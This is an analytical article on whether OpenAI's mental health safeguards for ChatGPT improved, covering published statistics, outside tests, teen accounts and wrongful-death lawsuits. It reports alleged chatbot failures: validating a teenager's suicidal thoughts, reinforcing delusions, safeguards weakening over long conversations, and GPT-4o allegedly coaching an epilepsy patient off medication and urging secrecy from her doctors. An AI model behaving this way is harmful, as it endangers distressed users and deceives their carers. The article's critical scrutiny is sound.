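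OpenAI did not explain why the training becomes less effective in long conversations. The likely reason is that a language model chooses each word based on everything already in the conversation, and after hundreds of messages that text can outweigh habits the model learned mostly from shorter examples. A model that has spent weeks agreeing with a user is then most likely to agree again. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a model's refusals make it more likely to behave well afterwards, and by the same logic its lapses should make further lapses more likely. This account is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains ChatGPT's failures. A distressed user can unintentionally create the same conditions that attackers exploit deliberately in long conversations.

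Classifiers have a related problem, because a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different if the user talked about dying an hour earlier. If the user has since opened a new chat, the model's input may not include that earlier warning sign.

### "Mitigated"

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a 120-day plan for users in crisis. It was starting to send some conversations showing signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 14 October Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes the post. The headline of Keegan's article, *Sam Altman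 says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*, replaced "mitigate" with "fixed".

Altman gave no figures when he said the problem had been mitigated. A modest improvement would have made his statement true, because mitigating a problem only means making it less severe. But he also used the statement to justify looser restrictions, and for that purpose the size of the remaining problem matters more than the improvement.

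OpenAI published records from deployment on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They describe an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, that the company deployed on 3 October.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
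| Fall in poor replies in real traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies to hard cases, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies to hard cases, judged automatically, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies to hard cases, judged automatically, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Each week, 0.15% of them had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which the news site HODL FM calculated was about 1.2 million people.

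OpenAI warns that such estimates could change materially, because the conversations are rare and hard to detect. Suppose 150 users in 100,000 are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 135 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so the estimate will be 235 instead of 150. A detector that misses people who hint at their plans would make the estimate too low.

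### Three ways of measuring an improvement

The 65% and 80% reductions come from real conversations, which makes them the most relevant to users. A poor reply is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's own written guides to good behaviour. OpenAI gave the size of each reduction but not the rate before or after it. A 65% fall could take the share of poor replies from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, a 3.5% rate would mean 42,000 poor replies a week and a 0.35% rate would mean 4,200.

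Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network of clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%, even though they were comparing the update with GPT-4o, an older model. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the total reduction since GPT-4o should have been about 74%, but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. These figures can all be correct because the measurements used different conversations. OpenAI put the larger improvements at the top of its announcement.

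The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Random guessing between two equally likely answers would produce agreement half the time. Part of the difficulty is therefore that experts don't share a single standard for a good reply.

The compliance rates come from automated grading of more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 91% for suicide and self-harm therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users received a poor reply. The rates are more useful for comparing models. On conversations involving severe symptoms such as psychosis, the earlier GPT-5 gave a fully compliant reply only 27% of the time, although OpenAI had described it in August as a meaningful improvement.

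OpenAI tested for the weakness it had admitted in August and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations. It did not say whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply to a risky message had an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 such messages would have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply.

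Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It gave no starting rates, but the rate for suicide and self-harm was at most two-thirds, because a higher rate could not rise by half. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. So before the update, the model was failing at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests, well after OpenAI had reported 95% reliability on a different set.

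The May update also addressed warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. These results come from OpenAI's internal tests.

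### Outsiders posing as users

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate invented three teenagers, Bridget, Sophie and Brad, whose cases concerned self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse, respectively. They judged more than half of ChatGPT's responses to 1,200 prompts harmful. This shows that ChatGPT did not reliably avoid harmful answers on these subjects. It doesn't show how often a typical teenager would receive one, because the researchers concentrated on dangerous subjects.

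The group then sent 120 prompts on the same kinds of subject to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025), published the day after Altman's post, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. The difference is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the answers are independent. The test is weak evidence that GPT-5 handled these requests worse, and it doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 handled them better.

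OpenAI had claimed such an improvement for mental health emergencies. Both findings could be right, because handling an emergency well is different from refusing a request for information. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers to some requests instead of refusing them. The company may consider such an answer safe, while the campaigners would count it as harmful.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect its early October improvements, according to Futurism. That was true, so the study can't be used to judge the update Altman was describing. British psychologists who tried ChatGPT-5 later that autumn said it had reinforced delusional beliefs and failed to flag risky behaviour, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025). Their findings are evidence that such failures could still happen,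 but don't show how often.

### ChatGPT for Teens

A better outside comparison came in October 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, promising stronger built-in protections and more notifications to parents. Researchers at the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, they ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of account, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Their report, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

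ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and the researchers praised several of its answers about eating disorders. But it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals they thought it should have made, and it fell below their 95% standard on three of the five most severe kinds of harm.

Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch and 23% afterwards, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. References to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The drop in hotline numbers is slightly larger than the margin of error of about nine points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new mode may not have caused it, because OpenAI could have changed other parts of ChatGPT between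 the two rounds of testing. An answer without a hotline number is also not always worse, since one reply the researchers praised told a girl with signs of physical danger to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

The dispute over parental alerts should be easier to settle. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR, in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), that the company has serious concerns about the method because a newly linked account takes several hours to become active. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical fault may have delayed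 messages. The older accounts would have had time to activate, so the results fit either explanation. The testers could find out which is right by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the conversations.

Even if OpenAI is right, parents need to know about the delay, because they may link the accounts on the evening they become worried. The delay can't explain why, in the same test, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

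Advocacy groups have an interest in alarming results, but this group's institute also takes money from the technology industry. Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation is among its funders.

### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The count doesn't distinguish encouragement from attempts to direct him to help, so the content of the messages matters much more.

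OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company said that if the harm had a cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. That may prove to be a good legal defence, but it is less convincing as a description of the safeguard, because OpenAI designed these protections for people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis.

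Two cases concern events after Altman's announcement. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that three months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT contributed to his suicide in April 2026. They say that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life and it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If their account is accurate, the case involved the kind of slowly developing risk that OpenAI's May update was meant to catch.

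The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and replied that it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died. More than three months earlier, it had published its clinicians' finding that the updated GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, but improvements to the default model did not automatically protect everyone using ChatGPT. OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, though a discussion of a medication schedule may not have looked like a crisis.

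These are allegations, and no court appears to have held a trial or decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths. The rulings so far are procedural and do not mean that a judge accepted the plaintiffs' account of events. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. A federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself can continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

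OpenAI has acknowledged some of the weaknesses the plaintiffs describe. Besides the problem with long conversations, it has written that GPT-4o in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The courts still have to decide whether such a weakness affected a particular person and whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). To prove deception, the states would generally have to show that OpenAI's statements misled consumers, which may be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading" protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, *Eight States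 Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

Timing will matter here too, because all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, though the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. An answer could take years. Florida filed a similar suit in June, and in August the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether it belonged in state or federal court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

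### What real conversations can show

The estimate of 1.2 million people a week could not have come from a test, because the tester decides how many prompts concern suicide. Real records also contain long histories, such as three months of a teenager's changing moods, which are harder for a researcher to imitate than a 50-message conversation. A test that uses only new accounts can miss part of a product's behaviour, such as the parental alerts that arrived only on older accounts.

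Short sessions can add up to a long chat history. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026). Someone who visits for ten minutes every night would count as a light user but still build up a very long record.

Records of use are much weaker evidence of whether ChatGPT caused a death. At an assumed suicide rate of ten per 100,000 a year, 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it shortly beforehand. A disturbing last conversation may have contributed to a death, or the person may have sought it out because they had already decided to die. The lawsuits can't show how common either is, because they come from families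 who found the conversations and could go to court. People whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend have no reason to sue, and OpenAI usually can't see what users do after closing the app.

To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it, but they can't ethically assign suicidal people to an unsafe version. They could instead compare users who receive a new safeguard early with similar users who receive it later. OpenAI already made this sort of comparison for schoolwork when it introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, and reported that teenagers with access sent more learning-related messages than those still waiting. It could do the same for crisis referrals and parental alerts, and publish the rates for both groups.
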